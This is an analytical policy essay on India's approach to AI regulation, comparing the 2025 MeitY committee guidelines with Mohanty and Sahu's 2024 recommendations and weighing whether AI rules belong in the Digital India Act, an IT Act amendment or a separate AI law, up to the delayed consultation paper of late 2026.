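In July 2025, MeitY formed a committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras to draft a national approach to AI governance. Mohanty was a member, according to the government's Press Information Bureau (2025) and the committee's report, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). MeitY released the report that November. The guidelines are not binding. Matthan (2025), another committee member, describes them in the column *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* as recommendations that the government may implement as it sees fit.

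Mohanty's influence is easy to find. The committee cites both of his papers, and its list of AI harms that existing laws can address includes all six examples from the 2024 paper, plus market manipulation. But the committee had eleven members, and its report does not record who wrote which part. The report's main recommendations compare with those of Mohanty and Sahu as follows.

| Issue | 2024 paper | 2025 guidelines |
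|---|---|---|
| General AI law | Not for now | Not needed at this stage |
| Gaps in existing law | Comprehensive gap analysis | Comprehensive review, then targeted amendments |
| Voluntary measures | Preferred for at least six to twelve months | Preferred for now; some may become mandatory as the industry matures |
| Liability | Clearer categories of company in the IT Act | Clearer categories, with liability graded by function, risk and due diligence |
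| New duties | Broad legal powers for the government to impose them | Enforcement by sectoral regulators, with new laws possible later |
| Coordination | Prime Minister's Office or National Security Council Secretariat | New AI Governance Group of ministries, regulators and advisory bodies |
| Evidence of harm | Market studies and reports by government agencies | National database of AI incidents |

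The most important difference is that the committee did not adopt Mohanty and Sahu's proposal for broad powers to impose duties on any class of company, although it expected regulators to make some voluntary measures mandatory eventually. If voluntary measures failed in an area that no regulator supervises, the government might have to change the law before it could act.

The incident database would help provide the evidence that the 2024 test requires. The committee wanted companies to report incidents without fear of penalties, which should encourage honesty. But reporting would be voluntary, and firms have a reason to keep quiet about their failures. Malhotra argues that reporting should be mandatory and public.

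The committee told regulators to avoid mandatory approvals "unless deemed necessary". A demand like MeitY's in March 2024 would be hard to reconcile with that advice. But the committee did not say when an approval becomes necessary, so the exception could be wide.

In *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, Sinha (2025) calls the guidelines "conspicuously light" on accountability and liability. In Sinha's view, the committee blamed weak enforcement without offering a real remedy. It also recommended graded liability while warning against stifling innovation, then fell back on self-regulation, according to Sinha. Sinha finds specific proposals only on deepfakes, a politically sensitive subject, and notes that the government left more controversial uses, such as facial recognition, largely alone.

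The criticism of the committee's approach to liability is right, because the committee named the factors that should determine a company's responsibility but did not say how liability would be divided between a developer and a business that uses its model when both contributed to the same harm. Sinha goes too far in saying that only deepfakes received specific treatment, because the committee also warned that people could misuse AI analysis of medical scans to learn the sex of a foetus, and asked for a review of the law against sex selection. It also observed that safe harbour would apparently not protect many AI systems that generate or modify content, which matters a great deal to chatbot companies.

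The government has at times made the guidelines sound stricter than they are. In December 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025) said that they "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". The committee wrote only that high-risk uses may require additional safeguards. Because the guidelines are voluntary, any restriction would have to come from existing laws and the regulators who enforce them.

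The committee explicitly based its view that India needed no separate AI law on its assessment of the risks at the time. Official opinion soon began to shift. In April 2026 a new government body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, was preparing to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies (Aryan, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, 2026). In July S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, who had written the foreword to the guidelines, said it was probably time to look at separate legislation (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026).

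## Whether the Digital India Act should carry AI rules

If the government decides that an AI harm needs a new rule, it must also choose which law to put it in. In 2023 MeitY's candidate was the Digital India Act, its planned replacement for the IT Act. By December 2026 the ministry had not published a draft of that bill, and ministers were promising a law on AI.

### What MeitY proposed in 2023

MeitY set out its plans in a slide presentation, *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), at a consultation in Bengaluru on 9 March 2023. The ministry released the slides the next day, according to Inc42's *Digital India Act* (2023). It argued that the IT Act dated from the early internet, when 5.5 million Indians were online, compared with 850 million in 2023.

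The main proposal on AI takes up one bullet point. MeitY wanted to define and regulate "hi-risk AI systems" through a legal and institutional framework for testing their quality. The framework would cover algorithmic accountability, security weaknesses, and the use of AI to target advertisements and moderate content. MeitY did not explain what made a system high-risk, who would test it, or what would happen if it failed. MeitY was firmer about spy-camera glasses, proposing "stringent regulation before market entry".

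Elsewhere in the slides, MeitY proposed giving people rights against discrimination and automated decision-making, and requiring digital businesses to assess their risks periodically and be more open about their algorithms. It listed AI as a type of intermediary, alongside online shops, search engines and games. It proposed separate rules for each type, and asked whether intermediaries should have safe harbour at all. The law firm Khaitan & Co predicted in *The Digital India Act* (2023) that any remaining protection would probably depend on intermediaries continuing to meet duties specific to their type.

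Less than a month later, Vaishnaw told Parliament in writing that the government was not considering an AI law or regulating the growth of AI, as PTI's *Govt not considering to regulate artificial intelligence growth* (2023) reported. When Chandrasekhar then spoke of regulating AI through the Digital India Act, PTI's commentary *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023) called it a U-turn. But MeitY had put high-risk AI in its slides before Vaishnaw's reply, so the government held both positions at once. The two are compatible if read narrowly, because an internet law that provides for testing risky systems is not an AI law and need not hold back the industry. Companies would still have struggled to tell whether to expect regulation.

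### The missing bill

In May 2023 the government expected to have a first draft of the Digital India Act in early June, according to Indian Broadcasting World's *Digital India Act to curb high-risk AI, enable innovation* (2023), but none followed. In December 2024 a member of Parliament's upper house asked whether the government was planning an AI law. Vaishnaw's written answer, *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), cited the IT Rules, the data protection law of 2023 and an advisory group, but did not mention the Digital India Act.

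A month later, IT secretary Krishnan called the existing framework for AI and intermediaries satisfactory for the moment in an interview with Grover (2025), *Will not rush in bringing Digital India Act*. AZB & Partners (2025) wrote that April that the government was still drafting the bill and reconsidering when to release it. With no draft in circulation, lawyers such as Mandal and Rishikaa (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, still described the Act from the 2023 slides. Singh (2025), in *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled*, reported that the Act was stalled by December 2025. That month, Krishnan said he preferred to avoid a new law "unless you absolutely have to", as quoted in IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

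### What Mohanty has said about the Act

Mohanty's most direct statement about the Act is one sentence in a chapter he wrote with Sahu for *A Tech Policy Planning Guide for India* (2024), by Bhandari, Kumar and colleagues. Mohanty and Sahu expected the Act to cover AI in the long term, but said the bill's status was unclear. The chapter concludes that "now is not the right time to regulate", but this advice applied to any new AI rules and did not single out the Act.

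In their longer paper, published eight days later, Mohanty and Sahu reported that MeitY was considering an amendment to the IT Act, which would take less time than passing the Digital India Act. They did not recommend one over the other. They also wrote that, although the government had begun public consultations on the Digital India Act, India needed a more focused debate on AI with a wider range of experts, covering issues such as bias, privacy, security and copyright.

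None of this amounts to a position on whether the Act should contain AI rules. It is reasonable to infer that Mohanty would not have wanted to delay a simple correction until the whole internet law was ready, because he and Sahu favoured targeted amendments wherever existing law was nearly adequate. He would probably also have objected to AI provisions drafted after a consultation mainly about social media and online safety. But neither inference rules out a well-drafted AI chapter in the Act.

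The two publications differ in emphasis. In the planning guide, Mohanty and Sahu found no clear justification for new AI regulation at that stage. In the paper, they asked for the government to have powers to create rights and duties. These positions are compatible if Parliament grants the powers first and the government uses them later. But granting the powers would itself take legislation, so their advice was not only to wait.

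### Four ways to make a rule

The government could address AI through an advisory, an amendment to the IT Act, provisions in the Digital India Act or a separate AI law.

| Instrument | Speed | Legal force | Scope | Ease of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Days or weeks | Not binding in itself | Can add nothing enforceable to existing duties | Ministry can replace it with another letter |
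| IT Act amendment | Needs Parliament, but the bill can be short | Binding | Mainly online services and computer crime, unless Parliament goes further | Parliament must change the act; the ministry can update rules under it |
| AI provisions in the Digital India Act | Must wait for the rest of a large bill | Binding | Wide range of digital businesses, with AI as one subject among many | As above |
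| Separate AI law | Needs a new bill, but not a new internet law | Binding | Could reach any developer or user of AI, including the state | As above |

An advisory is best for explaining a duty that companies already have. In March 2024, MeitY corrected its mistake in two weeks, which Parliament could hardly have done. But the ministry could also make the mistake quickly, because no one outside it had to approve the advisory. Such mistakes would do more damage under MeitY's draft rule tying advisories to safe harbour.

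MeitY can also amend the IT Rules, as it did for synthetic content in February 2026. This is quicker than changing the act and creates binding duties, but CMS points out that the rules bind only intermediaries. A bank that uses software to reject a loan application is not acting as an intermediary, so such a rule would not help the applicant.

The three statutory options could be similarly easy to correct. MeitY wanted the Digital India Act to set out principles and to "evolve through rules that can be updated", and Parliament could design an amendment or an AI law in the same way. The more important question is how much Parliament decides and how much it leaves to officials. A detailed statute may go out of date, but a very general one would let MeitY, which wrote the March advisory, decide the important parts.

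The main argument against putting AI rules in the Digital India Act is that it could be slow. The bill would also have to settle the future of safe harbour, protections for children, competition between digital companies and a new system for resolving online disputes, and any of these could delay an uncontroversial rule on AI. The Act suits problems that AI shares with the rest of the internet better, because a single decision about who is liable for online content would be better than separate ones for social networks and chatbots.

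### Where the paper's proposals would fit

Mohanty and Sahu wanted to update the IT Act's categories of liable firms, which may not fit AI companies. The usual distinction is between developers, which build models, and deployers, which use them. One startup founder told them that India's advantage lies in applications, so rules for deployers need particular care.

This proposal needs legislation, but an amendment would be enough. The 2023 slides suggest treating "AI" as a single type of intermediary, which is a poor approach because it would put the maker of a language model in the same class as a small firm that builds a tutoring app on it. The intermediary label also makes little sense for a hospital that uses AI to read scans, because the hospital carries no one else's content.

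The question is still unsettled. In the parliamentary session that opened in July 2026, an MP asked whether generative AI services and chatbots count as intermediaries. Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, replied that it depends on the service, what the AI system does and the relevant legal provisions (Nadkarni, 2026, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*). That probably describes current law correctly, but a company could not use it to plan.

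The powers to create rights and impose duties also need a statute. Mohanty and Sahu wanted these powers to reach "any class of entities", which would stretch an act about electronic records and online services. Powers that cover banks, employers and hospitals would fit more naturally in a separate law. Wherever Parliament puts them, it should define what evidence the government must publish before using them and say whether they include the power to require approval before a launch. Pre-launch approval remains a risk. Nadkarni reports that MeitY's notices to WhatsApp about a new username feature raised questions about whether safe harbour was becoming a system for such approval.

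Mohanty and Sahu suggested strengthening enforcement by giving MeitY more resources or creating a new regulator. Giving MeitY more resources needs money more than legislation. A new regulator would almost certainly need an act of Parliament to give it independence and investigative powers, but it is the better option because a ministry that writes the rules and promotes the industry should not also judge complaints.

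The Digital India Act fits this proposal best. In its slides, MeitY complained that the IT Act had no unified regulator and no swift way to resolve disputes, and it proposed a dedicated inquiry agency and a specialised system of adjudication. Victims of deepfakes and of ordinary online scams could both use these bodies, so they would be worth having even if the Act had no AI chapter.

### The case for a dedicated AI law

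Some of the lawyers Mohanty and Sahu consulted wanted a separate law to deal with the unintended effects of AI as its use spreads across India. One expert gave the example of a hospital that collects health data for a diagnosis and then trains a model on it without the patient's knowledge, and thought that consent-based rules "break down completely" in such cases. Yet Mohanty and Sahu list training on personal data without consent among the harms that existing statutes can address. The disagreement is about whether those statutes work in practice when the patient never finds out, and only the gap analysis that Mohanty and Sahu recommended could resolve it.

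In another chapter of the planning guide by Bhandari and colleagues, Ajay Kumar, a former defence secretary who chairs a technology investment fund, argued for an AI law because it would foster trust. He preferred specific obligations to broad principles, given India's "current awareness of AI governance", presumably meaning that many companies would not know how to apply principles alone. He proposed that a committee led by a retired Supreme Court judge draft the law. This would be slow, but the draft would receive more legal scrutiny than the March advisory did.

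A law could also help business. Mohanty and Sahu report the view that the IT Act encouraged Indian e-commerce by giving companies legal certainty. The comparison has limits, since the IT Act made electronic records and signatures legally valid, while most AI bills impose duties. But a law that specified when a startup is liable for a model built by someone else would provide similar certainty.

Recent court cases support both sides. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI interim relief against OpenAI, finding at that preliminary stage that the Copyright Act's fair-dealing exception covered the storage of ANI's work for training. In August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes about a government minister and his family. Nadkarni notes that the Bombay court also asked why victims had to go to court over clearly abusive material. Judges can evidently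 apply old laws to AI, but a cabinet minister can afford a lawsuit more easily than most people, and a court deciding one case cannot set up a complaints system for everyone else.

The best objection to a comprehensive law is that AI is used for too many different things. A scholar told Mohanty and Sahu that such a law might lack the necessary nuance and context. A bank regulator knows more about credit scoring than a general AI regulator would, and overlapping duties could further burden crowded courts. This objection is weaker for hiring software, because employers have no sector regulator comparable to the central bank.

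Others want a law for reasons that would fail Mohanty and Sahu's test. Jain and Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, call for comprehensive legislation centred on protecting workers and on geopolitical resilience. Mohanty and Sahu prefer retraining, which may be the better remedy for workers whose jobs have disappeared, but it does nothing for someone whom an automated system manages or dismisses unfairly.

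The most convincing proposal is a short AI law that defines developers and deployers, gives people a right to learn about and challenge important automated decisions, and leaves technical standards to sector regulators. This law would be narrower than the comprehensive one Mohanty and Sahu opposed, and the powers they requested would make up much of it, whatever Parliament called it.

### The government's change of course in 2026

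In June 2026 Vaishnaw said that India needed a new law because "the world of AI is very different" from the world of 2000, when Parliament passed the IT Act. Azdhan (2026), in *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law*, described this as a reversal of Vaishnaw's 2023 reply to Parliament. Vaishnaw was already consulting industry, according to exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* (2026). On 9 July Krishnan said the government would hold discussions with interested groups and begin drafting. Nadkarni observed that the measure's form, scope and relationship with existing laws remained open.

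On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI safety within a month and singled out deepfakes as a danger. He said that legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry would have to take primary responsibility for the risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he said that the risks now warranted a law and that the consultation would begin in the coming weeks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

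Mohanty's 2024 work does not show what he thinks of this plan. He and Sahu opposed a general AI law only for the time being, and the longest period of self-regulation they specified was twelve months, which ended in November 2025. Their criteria can still help judge the government's case. A consultation on AI alone is closer to the focused debate they wanted than the Digital India Act's meetings were. But the age of the IT Act is not a market failure, and MeitY has already made binding rules on deepfakes. To meet their standard, the paper would have to identify harms that those rules and other existing laws do not cover.

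MeitY published no consultation paper that month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the delay, which came amid global concern about AI and encryption. New capabilities may well change what a law should contain, but MeitY may never publish if it waits for the technology to settle. A consultation binds no one and could include questions about the newest models, so these developments are a weak reason to postpone it.
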